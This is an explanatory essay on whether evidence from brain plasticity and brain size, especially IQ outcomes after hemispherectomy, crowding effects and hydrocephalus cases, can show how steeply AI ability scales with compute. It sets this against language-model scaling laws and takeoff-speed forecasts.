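# What brain plasticity and brain size say about how easily intelligence scales

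## The argument and the terms it uses

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) progress have little direct evidence about systems that outperform people at everything, so some look to biology. Brains are learning systems too, and they vary in size, so comparing large brains with small ones might show how much ability extra size adds. If it adds a lot, and AI follows a similar pattern, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a few years. If it adds little, that could take decades.

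The argument has three steps:

1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, learns most of what it does by one general procedure.
2. The same procedure yields more ability in a bigger brain.
3. Developers can enlarge AI systems with that property far faster than evolution enlarged brains.

Each step of the argument needs its own evidence. A cortex could learn everything by one procedure and still gain little from extra size. And a bigger brain could be cleverer because evolution changed its design as well as its size.

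### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends electrical pulses to other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) uses round figures of about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses for the human brain, or a thousand synapses per neuron. The cortex is central to perception, language and reasoning.

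An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, is roughly analogous to a brain. It consists of simple connected units, and each connection has a number, called a parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the network's outputs. People therefore often compare a synapse to a parameter, and the size of a brain to the size of a network.

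Brain size can be compared with model size only roughly. Beren Millidge, in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), estimated that the brain's two main language areas hold 400 to 700 million neurons, and converted these into 400 to 700 billion parameters, about the size of the biggest language models of that year. The conversion assumes a thousand parameters per neuron, and assuming ten thousand would make the parameter estimate ten times larger. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists deeper differences. Real neurons communicate in spikes, while artificial ones pass continuous values, and real neurons are far more complex. The standard method for training artificial networks is also biologically implausible.

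A forecaster who wants to know only the effect of a tenfold increase can compare brains with brains and networks with networks, without knowing how many parameters correspond to a synapse.

### One procedure, more of it, faster

Cannell contrasts two pictures of the mind. On the "evolved modularity" view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the mind is a collection of specialised programs, each evolved for a problem such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. On the "universal learning" view, people learn all their significant mental skills. The innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small stock of simple circuits.

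The claim that the cortex is uniform also has weaker versions. Steven Byrnes, in *My computational framework for the brain*, holds that it is true only to a first approximation, because the learning algorithm is the same everywhere but its settings, such as the threshold for forming new connections, differ between regions. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in a 2016 email conversation that the foundation Open Philanthropy published, distinguished a common learning rule from a common computation. Nearly every artificial network uses one learning rule throughout, yet its parts end up doing very different things. The argument from brains to AI requires only the common learning rule. Below, a *brain-like learning algorithm* is a general procedure that learns many different skills from experience, as some researchers think the cortex does.

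Cannell points out that a genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons but has no room to do so for billions. Evolution therefore has to build big regions by repeating a simple pattern, and a bigger region need not have a more intricate design. In *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests why extra neurons might help. People have more concepts to store than neurons to store them in, so each neuron has to serve several concepts at once, which makes it less precise. With more neurons, each could serve fewer concepts. This is a conjecture about brains, though a reasonable one.

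Artificial neural networks can be scaled up much faster than brains evolved. Brains in the human line have roughly tripled in size since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 networks for a single paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and the largest was over 200 times the size of the smallest.

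### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a regular relation between the size of a learning system (or its data or compute) and its performance. For language models, programs that learn by predicting text, the usual yardstick is the loss. It is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next, and it falls as the predictions improve. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs, and the part of it that concerns size is

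L(N) = E + A/N^a

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The constants A and a come from the fit. A sets the starting amount of avoidable loss, and the exponent a sets how quickly that loss shrinks as N grows.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and got a noticeably better fit, because the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478. With a billion parameters, the avoidable part of the loss, A/N^a, is 0.357 and the total loss is 2.174. The total falls to 1.978 with ten billion parameters and to 1.889 with a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the avoidable part by 0.45, so it reduces the loss by less than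 half as much as the previous tenfold increase did.

Those totals assume an unlimited supply of text. With a finite supply, the formula has another penalty term, B/D^b, where D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model that is too small for its data cannot represent what the data contain, while one that is too big has parameters that are never properly trained.

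Training a larger model takes much more compute. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, and their study led to a working rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. They redid the analysis under three readings of the counts,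 and the ratio stayed near 20 each time.

Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so compute grows as the square of model size. The table applies this relation using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, whose values for the data penalty are B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
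| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Training compute grows with the square of model size only if developers follow that recipe. An earlier recipe, which Hoffmann and colleagues set out to correct, called for a model 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times the data when the compute budget grew tenfold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. Many developers train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. There is no reason to expect that evolution followed the recipe either. An animal with a brain three times bigger does not automatically get three times as long to learn, and if its lifetime stays the same, its lifetime compute only triples.

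### IQ, g and effective compute

Loss measures text prediction. The evidence about people comes in different units.

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the *standard deviation* (SD), the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. On a bell curve, about 68% of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145, three SDs above the average. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise what the scores share in a single statistical factor, called the general factor or *g*. An IQ score is an imperfect estimate of *g*.

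IQ measures how a person ranks relative to other people, so someone with an IQ of 150 does not have one and a half times the ability of someone with an IQ of 100. Far above the human range, there are no people to calibrate the scale, and a phrase like "ten SDs above average" is an extrapolation. There is also no agreed formula for converting loss into IQ points, so the drop from 2.131 to 1.955 in the table could correspond to a slight or a huge gain in ability.

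AI also improves through better algorithms. Forecasters combine this with growth in compute in a single measure, *effective compute*, which is the raw training compute that would give the same result without the better algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the operations for the same result, a run of 10²⁴ operations with that method counts as 3 × 10²⁴. A factor of ten, in either kind of compute, is an *order of magnitude* (OOM). In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt asks how much ability each tenfold increase yields once AI matches the best people, a question that brain data might help answer. Greenblatt describes the piece as unusually speculative and confusing.

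*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from economically useful to far beyond human ability. The forecaster Tom Davidson measures the time from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The *effective FLOP gap* is the factor by which effective compute must increase to get from the first to the second.

### Smoothness and steepness

Smoothness is the absence of jumps in ability as size grows, and steepness is how much ability each tenfold increase in size adds. People often confuse the two and assume that progress without jumps must be slow. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) illustrates the difference with the face of Mount Everest, which is smooth because any point is almost level with the point a millimetre away, but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

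Scaling can be very smooth and still shallow, as the loss of language models shows. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the first well-known scaling law for these models had loss falling as compute to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by only 11%. The law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, which let developers predict the loss of an expensive model from cheaper ones.

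Suppose, for simplicity, that ability rises by s SDs for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and that effective compute grows by r factors of ten a year. AI then crosses a distance of d SDs in d/(s × r) years. The range from three SDs below the human average to three above it contains 99.7% of people, and crossing it means d = 6. The values of s and r below are illustrative.

| Ability per tenfold of compute | Compute grows 3.2× a year | Compute grows 10× a year | Compute grows 100× a year |
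|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 24 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 1 SD | 12 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 3 SD | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Every cell describes a straight line with no jumps, yet the crossing takes from one year to 24, depending on the cell. We therefore can't infer takeoff speed just from the fact that ability rises smoothly with brain size. Takeoff speed depends on the slope and on how fast compute grows. Compute growth depends on money, chips and algorithms, and no study of brains can settle it.

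Units also matter, because brain data relate ability to tenfold increases in size rather than compute. If compute grows as the square of size, a slope of 4 SDs per tenfold increase in size is only 2 SDs per tenfold increase in compute, and the crossing takes twice as long.

A curve can fit the data well and still leave the slope uncertain outside the data's range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of language-model training runs and looked for alternative curves that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Those were controlled experiments on nearly identical systems. Brains differ in much more than size, so a slope estimated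 from brain data should have even wider error bars.

Plasticity is the brain's ability to change its wiring and move functions after injury or with experience. The most drastic case follows hemispherectomy, surgery that removes or disconnects half of the brain. Forecasters use plasticity as evidence that the cortex learns by one general procedure, and they use differences between species to argue that this procedure yields more ability in a bigger brain. They use variation among people, above all the link between brain volume and IQ, to estimate how steeply ability rises with brain size around the human level.

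## What people can do with half a brain

Each of the brain's two hemispheres controls the opposite side of the body and processes the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere handles most language processing. After a hemispherectomy, many people talk, read and go to school, and a few finish university, because the remaining hemisphere takes on functions it would not normally perform. People therefore cite these patients when arguing for a general learning procedure.

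The same cases could undermine the next step of the argument, that a bigger brain should bring more ability. If people lost no ability when they lost a hemisphere, extra cortex would seem to add nothing. So it matters how much these patients lose, as well as how much they recover.

### The operation and who gets it

Surgeons can disable one hemisphere of the brain in several ways, all of which leave the patient with only the other one working. An anatomical hemispherectomy removes the whole hemisphere. A hemidecortication removes the cortex and leaves the deeper structures. A hemispherotomy removes little tissue but cuts the fibres that join the hemisphere to the rest of the brain. The anthropologist John Hawks (2007), in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, points out that surgeons now rarely do the anatomical version, so the familiar pictures of a half-empty skull are misleading.

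Nearly all the patients are children with frequent seizures that start in one hemisphere and that drugs do not control. Many have cortical dysplasia, a malformation of the cortex that arises before birth. In an extreme form, hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere is enlarged and abnormal. Others have Rasmussen's encephalitis, a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere that usually strikes a child who had been developing normally. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* (Ronne, Khoshnood and Santoro, 2026) gives its frequency as 2.4 people per 10 million. Most of the remaining patients had a stroke around birth or have malformed blood vessels.

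The removed hemisphere is therefore usually diseased already. Hawks cites a 1999 study in which Prayson and colleagues examined tissue from 37 patients. They found significant abnormalities in all but two, and brain scans of those two showed signs of an old stroke. Hawks adds that in most patients the healthier hemisphere has taken over some functions before the operation.

Doctors also choose candidates for the surgery partly by the state of the other hemisphere. *Hemispherotomy for Pediatric Post-Traumatic Epilepsy* (Akouri, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) describes five boys with epilepsy after head injuries. Their hospital required severe damage mainly on one side, seizures that started on that side, and at most minor damage on the other. All five stopped having seizures, but their cognitive results were mixed.

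### The range of outcomes

One of the most complete series comes from Johns Hopkins Hospital, where surgeons performed hemispherectomies on 79 children between 1968 and 1997. *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed up all but eight of them, of whom four had died, two had moved out of reach and two declined. On average, the children were 7.2 years old at surgery and were followed up 5.4 years later. Most took a standard IQ test, but some of the youngest or most disabled received a developmental quotient instead, which is developmental age as a percentage of actual age.

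For 53 of the children the team also had scores from before the operation.

| Cause of the epilepsy | Children | Mean age at first seizure | Mean age at surgery | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's encephalitis | 31 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 15 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Stroke or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

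None of these changes is statistically significant. The mean across all 53 children fell from about 68 to about 66. The scores of 34 children changed by less than 15 points, while 11 children lost more than that and eight gained more. Because IQ is relative to age, a child whose score held steady kept learning for years with one hemisphere, at about the same pace relative to other children as before. That is impressive, although most of them learned slowly. Only 14 of the 71 attended ordinary classes without extra help, and 30 needed full-day special education.

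Results look worse in later series. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) covers 296 children who had the operation between 2000 and 2016. At the last test, 11% scored above 85, the bottom of the study's normal range, compared with 84% of the general population. Another 16% were mildly impaired (70 to 84), 22% were moderately impaired (55 to 69), and 51% scored below 55, which is more than three standard deviations below average. The surgery stopped seizures in 84% of the children. The team had no scores from before surgery, so we can't tell how much of the impairment was already there.

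For some patients, the outcome depends on which side was operated on. Among children with Rasmussen's encephalitis at Johns Hopkins, the mean IQ was 66 after losing the left hemisphere and 78 after losing the right. The gap was wider for understanding words, at 66 against 89. Part of this difference existed before surgery. *Global Neurocognitive Outcomes and Daily Living Skills after Pediatric Hemispherectomy* (Paul, 2026) reports a similar gap in a preliminary analysis of 35 people aged 9 to 41, with a mean IQ of 63 after left-sided surgery and 81 after right-sided surgery. Paul left out patients who could not speak, had a major malformation in the remaining hemisphere, or had delays that predated the seizures. Even so, the highest score was 98, and about 19 of 35 people from the general population would score higher than that.

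Tests also miss some of what people can and cannot do. Participants in Paul's research rated their everyday skills above average overall, but people who knew them reported impairment, especially in practical matters such as self-care and work. Gwern's essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* cites a 2013 study by Moosa and colleagues in which five of 24 adult patients had paid jobs.

Outcomes can vary widely within a single series of patients. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports that six patients (26%) had impairments too severe for them to take part in ordinary social life, while two others had finished university and held driving licences. Hawks retells the story of a girl who recovered well, though her case should not be taken as typical. By the age of seven she was having up to 20 seizures a day. She lost her left hemisphere at seven and a half and spent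 six weeks in a coma. Two years later her IQ was 98, and three years after that she was getting As and Bs at school, with some help in mathematics.

### Six adults at the top of the range

Much of the interest in half brains comes from studies of such successes. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, scanned six high-functioning adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. The team also reported their scores on two parts of an IQ test, verbal comprehension and perceptual organisation (such as assembling patterns), both of which use the IQ scale.

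| Hemisphere lost | Cause | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Left | Stroke around birth | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| Right | Rasmussen's encephalitis | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Right | Cortical dysplasia | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

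The mean verbal score is 105.5, slightly above average, and one of the six scored higher than almost 90% of people. The mean perceptual score is 85, so even these six have a perceptual deficit of about one SD. All of them did better on the verbal part, whichever hemisphere they had lost.

They are also a selected group. In Caltech's news article about the study, *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections*, Paul, a member of the team, speaks of people with "optimal outcomes". In a later experiment, *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (2021), Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues tested four adults, three of whom had lost the right hemisphere and had a mean IQ of 94. They explicitly excluded anyone with autism, psychosis, premature birth or a major medical condition, among other things. Such people can show what one hemisphere is able to support, but not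 what losing a hemisphere does to an average person.

The 2019 scans measured brain activity while the participants lay at rest. Regions whose activity rises and falls together count as one network, and healthy people share a standard set of these networks. Kliemann and colleagues divided each patient's surviving hemisphere into 200 patches belonging to seven networks and compared it with the matching hemisphere in 1,482 healthy people. Links within each network had normal strength, but links between networks were unusually strong, with four of the six patients above the 95th percentile and another above the 90th. The team suggested that these stronger links may be how the brain reorganises.

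Later work weakens that interpretation. *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, a conference abstract, covers patients whose disconnected hemisphere was left in the skull. That hemisphere also had the standard networks, with stronger links between them than in healthy people. The two patients in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* also kept organised networks in the disconnected hemisphere, although its blood supply had fallen. A disconnected hemisphere cannot guide what the person says or does, so if it shows the same pattern as the surviving hemisphere, the pattern is poor evidence that the surviving one has reorganised to do more.

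### Recognising words and faces

In 2022 Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and their colleagues tested how well people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood could recognise words and faces. In adults the left hemisphere normally specialises in printed words and the right in faces. According to the hospital group UPMC, testing remotely allowed the team to recruit 40 participants, a very large number for this kind of study. Participants saw two words that differed by at most one letter, such as "soap" and "soup", or two faces, each for a fraction of a second, and had to decide whether the two were the same.

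On average, the patients answered correctly more than 80% of the time and scored less than 10% below the control group. It made little difference which hemisphere they had lost. A right hemisphere can therefore learn to read well, and a left one can learn to recognise faces well.

The percentages make the patients' loss look a little smaller than it is, because anyone can get about half the answers right on a same-or-different task by guessing. If the controls scored 90% and the patients 82%, for example, the controls would be 40 points above guessing and the patients 32. That is a loss of a fifth, which is still much less than half. Telling "soap" from "soup" is also far easier than solving the reasoning problems in an IQ test, and a brain with little capacity to spare might cope with the first and struggle with the second.

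### The crowding effect

If one hemisphere has to perform functions that two normally share, some of them may suffer, which neuropsychologists call the *crowding effect*. In the classic version, language moves to the right hemisphere after early damage to the left, and the child ends up with fairly good language but poor spatial skills. Crowding matters for the argument about brain size because it implies that cortex is a limited resource, even when it can learn many different things.

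Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, looked for a physical trace of crowding in 22 people who had had a hemispherotomy and 20 healthy controls. They counted a patient as showing crowding if verbal IQ was at least 10 points higher than performance IQ, the non-verbal half of the test. The patients with crowding had a median verbal IQ of 85.5 and a median performance IQ of 64.5. The others had 71.5 and 73.5. Averaging each group's two medians gives similar results, 75 and 72.5. But sorting patients by the difference between their two scores tends to produce this pattern anyway, so it doesn't establish that the remaining hemispheres had a similar total capacity, divided differently between verbal and non-verbal abilities.

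The brain scans are better evidence, because the sorting does not guarantee their result. Bisten and colleagues measured fractional anisotropy in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the main language areas on the left and has a counterpart on the right. Fractional anisotropy indicates how strongly water in the tissue moves in a single direction, and tends to be higher where fibres are dense, well insulated or neatly aligned. Among people who had lost the use of the left hemisphere, it was 1.69 SDs higher in the right-hand bundle in those with crowding than in those without. The difference came from a part of the bundle near the rear language area. There was no such difference among people who had surgery on the right side, or in a second bundle chosen for comparison because it is not mainly a language tract.

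This fits the idea that the right hemisphere builds up its language wiring at the expense of something else. But only 12 of the patients had surgery on the left. The team scanned patients only after surgery, so these patients may have had an unusual bundle from the start. Nine of the 34 patients who enrolled could not complete the scans, which again skews the sample toward more able patients.

*Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, a study of children who had lost a smaller area at the back of one hemisphere, supports the same conclusion. Children who had surgery on the left side did worse than controls at visual recognition in general, but those who had it on the right did not. The researchers suggest that after left-sided surgery, the right hemisphere had to take on word recognition in addition to its usual work.

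Crowding is far from universal, though. The Johns Hopkins children who lost the left hemisphere to Rasmussen's encephalitis scored about equally low on understanding words (66) and copying shapes (69), so language was not preserved at the expense of spatial skill. Many of them had learned to speak before they fell ill, so the right hemisphere started taking over language late. Kliemann's four right-sided patients had lost the hemisphere that normally does much of the perceptual work, which is a simpler explanation for their weak perceptual scores than crowding.

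### Disease, age and the missing baseline

To measure how losing a hemisphere affects IQ, we would need to know how each child would have scored with two healthy hemispheres, which nobody knows. In the Johns Hopkins study, the children were tested before surgery, but after an average of more than three years of seizures. Even early tests come after the disease begins, since families have no reason to have a healthy child's IQ tested. Ronne and colleagues describe one child with Rasmussen's encephalitis whose doctors arranged tests 20 weeks after the disease began. The child was having more than 20 seizures a day by then and scored low average.

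The Rasmussen's group lets us roughly estimate how losing a hemisphere affects IQ, because most of these children developed normally until the disease struck. Their mean IQ was 80.5 just before surgery and 75.7 at follow-up, a loss of about 5 points. No one recorded their scores before the disease, but if the mean was 100, the total loss was about 24 points. The smaller figure probably understates the effect of losing the hemisphere, because the disease had already ruined much of the tissue and the end of the seizures should have helped. The larger figure probably overstates it, because it includes harm from seizures, drugs and lost schooling. The effect is therefore probably between 5 and 24 points.

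Children with dysplasia never had a healthy period, so not even that is possible for them. Their remaining hemisphere may also be abnormal. Ramantani and colleagues found that children with visible abnormalities in that hemisphere had about half the odds of a better outcome. At Johns Hopkins, the dysplasia patients who still had seizures after the operation had a mean IQ of 29, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Pulsifer and colleagues took very low scores as a sign that the whole brain was not working properly. We can therefore learn very little about what half a healthy cortex can do from a score of 37 in such a child.

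The evidence does not show that children do better the earlier they have surgery, even though younger brains are more plastic. *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly* (Pepi, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2022) followed four children for at least five years. All four became free of seizures and stopped taking medication. Two had surgery at 16 months and at two years and nine months, and they later scored 73 and 62. The other two had it at three months and at two months, and they scored 49 and below 40. Four children are too few to prove much, and the one with the lowest score also carried a harmful mutation in the PTEN gene. But surgery in the first months of life does not guarantee a good result. In earlier series, 70 to 92% of patients with hemimegalencephaly had moderate or severe intellectual disability.

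Older patients can recover a surprising amount. Hawks describes a 1999 study by Boatman and colleagues of six children aged 7 to 14 who had lost the left hemisphere. All had spoken normally for at least five years before they fell ill. Within 4 to 16 days of surgery, they could tell speech sounds apart better than they could shortly before it. Their other language skills remained severely impaired for at least six months. After a year, they understood speech at least as well as before surgery, but they had trouble naming things and spoke mostly in single words. One person in Kliemann's 2021 group had the operation at 20. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning man who lost the use of a hemisphere in adulthood after a massive stroke. Six years later, he too had unusually strong links between networks, so this pattern can also occur when the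 damage happens in adulthood.

Studies differ on how age relates to cognitive outcome. *Characterizing cognitive and neuropsychological outcomes following pediatric hemispherectomy*, a conference abstract, reports no link between cognitive outcome and age at first seizure or surgery. Ramantani and colleagues found that children whose epilepsy began later did better, and Paul also found more impairment after early onset. The review *Peri-Insular Hemispherotomy* cites a study of 25 children under three in which a longer wait between first seizure and surgery was associated with worse cognition. These findings are compatible. Epilepsy that starts in the first weeks of life usually comes from a malformation, while a child who falls ill at six has had six years of healthy development. Early surgery limits the harm from seizures but often goes to children with the most severe brain abnormalities.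 Because these operations aren't assigned at random, the effects of age and disease are hard to separate.

"Half a brain" is also an exaggeration. At Johns Hopkins, 77 of the 79 operations were hemidecortications, which spare structures deep in the hemisphere. All the methods leave the brainstem and the cerebellum, which helps control movement and holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. A person who loses the cortex of one hemisphere therefore loses roughly half of the cortex's neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's. The cerebellum can still be affected, however, and both patients in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization* had reduced blood flow in the half of it that works with the disconnected hemisphere.

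### People who never had a second hemisphere

A few people lose a hemisphere before birth, which removes some of these complications. In hemihydranencephaly, an artery supplying the brain probably becomes blocked during pregnancy, and fluid replaces nearly all of the cortex on that side. *Hemihydranencephaly* (Pavone, Nigro and colleagues, 2013) collects the nine clear cases in the medical literature. Only two of these people are known to have had seizures, so most did not have the childhood epilepsy that harms surgical patients.

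A 36-year-old man with no left hemisphere had normal language and intelligence, as far as his doctors could tell, and learned of his condition only as an adult. A 13-year-old boy with no right hemisphere also seemed cognitively normal. But a 21-year-old had severe intellectual disability, and a two-year-old girl was blind and developmentally delayed. There is no information about cognition for two of the nine people.

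Only two children in the group have IQ scores from age five or later. One girl had a non-verbal IQ of 69 at five. Pavone's own patient, a boy without a left hemisphere, had scored 45 when very young. By 12 he had an IQ of 72 and was attending an ordinary school with a support teacher. His verbal score of 70 was lower than his performance score of 80, the reverse of what crowding predicts.

Pavone and colleagues conclude that one hemisphere and an apparently intact brainstem are sufficient for higher cognitive function. The normal cases support this, but both measured scores are about two standard deviations below average, and the two people who seemed normal have no published IQ. Publication is also selective, and it is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. Doctors like to write up a man who lives normally with half his cortex, but other people like him may never have a brain scan.

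### Hydrocephalus and the missing brain

Stronger claims come from cases of hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses it against the skull. In a 1980 *Science* article by the journalist Roger Lewin, the neurologist John Lorber described a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain". Lorber said a scan showed a layer of tissue about a millimetre thick where there should have been 45 millimetres. If that were right, brain size would hardly matter, and comparing large and small brains would be useless for forecasting.

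Hawks gives several reasons to doubt it. Scanners of the 1970s could barely resolve a millimetre. In a healthy person the cortex is only about two millimetres thick, and most of the 45 millimetres is white matter, the wiring that connects regions. Hydrocephalus mainly reduces the white matter, so a thin layer could still contain a large share of the neurons. Lorber also claimed that half of the patients whose skulls were 95% full of fluid had IQs above 100, the same share as in the general population, even though many patients in the group were severely disabled. And Lorber looked for people who were doing well, which Hawks compares to studying rollover crashes by interviewing only those who walked away.

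Gwern went through the later literature and found little to support the story. Lorber never published the scans or data behind it, named the IQ test or said when the student took it. Feuillet and colleagues (2007) reported another frequently cited case, a French civil servant with a greatly enlarged fluid space. He had a job, a wife and children, but his IQ was 75. (Some writers give 84, his best result on one part of the test.) One author has counted him as independent confirmation of Lorber, even though his IQ was 51 points below the student's.

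The brain scan that often accompanies the story of the mathematician comes from a 2012 review by Oliveira and colleagues. Its caption describes a patient with severe cognitive and motor impairments, so the scan does not show the mathematician. The researchers had copied the images from elsewhere and misdescribed their origin, and the journal retracted the paper.

Some people with hydrocephalus live normal lives, particularly with early treatment, and Lorber was right that doctors had been too pessimistic about them. But fluid volume is a poor measure of lost neurons. Gwern expects that careful counts would show far less neuron loss than the scans suggest, and that people with greater losses would do worse. Until someone makes those counts, we can't use hydrocephalus to estimate how much ability a given number of neurons provides.

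### Spare capacity and what it costs to lose it

People can manage without a large part of the cortex, but not without all of it. One hemisphere can support speech, reading, schooling and, in the best cases, an overall IQ in the 90s. Gwern cites reports that infants born without either hemisphere barely respond to what happens around them and rarely live for more than a few years.

This supports the idea of a general learning procedure, within limits. The two hemispheres are near mirror images, and when language moves to the right, it largely settles in the counterparts of the areas that would have handled it on the left. The evidence would be stronger if language had moved to cortex with quite different connections. Experiments that reroute an animal's nerves come closer to testing this. Movement and vision recover less well than language. Hawks notes that all hemispherectomy patients have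 some paralysis on the side of the body opposite the removed hemisphere, and many also lose half of their field of view. A general learning procedure can do little to restore movement or vision when the connections it needs are gone.

Spare capacity also differs between adults and children. Gwern compares the brain to an artificial network that engineers prune after training. They can often delete a large share of its connections with little loss, but a network that starts at the smaller size tends to learn the same task less well, so the extra connections are useful during learning. An adult who loses a hemisphere resembles the pruned network, since much of the learning is already done. A child who loses a hemisphere before birth has to learn everything with the other one. By this comparison, an adult who recovers well may still have benefited from having both hemispheres in childhood.

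The patients with the best-documented histories ended up well below average, and even Kliemann's high-functioning adults had weak perceptual scores. We would expect this if more cortex brings more ability, but the range of losses, from 5 to 24 IQ points, is too wide to settle how steeply ability rises with size. It can still be compared with the loss that the link between brain volume and IQ predicts for a halved brain. Surgery also removes tissue from a brain whose two hemispheres developed to work together, whereas a naturally small brain organises itself at that size throughout its development. Losing half a cortex may therefore lower ability by more than growing twice as much cortex would raise it.

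## Whether the cortex runs one general learning algorithm

Because the two hemispheres are so alike, hemispherectomy is a weak test of whether the cortex uses a general learning procedure. A tougher test is to send a patch of cortex signals it doesn't normally get. Experimenters did this in ferrets by redirecting signals from the eye to cortex that normally processes sound. Blindness and early strokes do something comparable in people. Most researchers accept the basic results but disagree about whether the cortex learned a new function or applied its usual one to new input.

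### From Mountcastle to AI

The idea that the cortex works in much the same way everywhere goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons stacked in a column through the thickness of the cortex tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same part of the body. In a 1978 essay he argued that columns like these are the basic unit of the whole cortex, and that they all do roughly the same thing to their inputs. On this view, visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes. Mountcastle relied heavily on anatomical evidence that pieces of cortex from different regions look much alike under a microscope. The resemblance is suggestive, but small differences in wiring could greatly change what a circuit does.

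Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* builds on Mountcastle, treating each region as a general-purpose circuit that learns from whatever data reach it. Cannell admits that neuroscientists have long found each area in the same place and doing the same thing from one brain to the next, which seems to favour evolved modules. But a uniform cortex could also produce that pattern if the nerves from the eyes, ears and skin arrive at the same places in everyone.

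Cannell also points out that many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when trained on suitable sensory data, and calls this a computational proof of the one-algorithm hypothesis. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, because two areas of cortex could develop the same features while running different algorithms. *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by Cannell's company Vast, treats the progress of AI since the essay as validation. That progress shows that general learning procedures can work very well, but not that the cortex uses one.

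In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex) and the cerebellum start out useless to the animal and become useful only by learning during its life. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The brainstem and hypothalamus are mostly hardwired, and they supply the goals and rewards that guide the learning. Byrnes separates this proposal from the claim that the cortex runs the same learning algorithm everywhere, since a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch.

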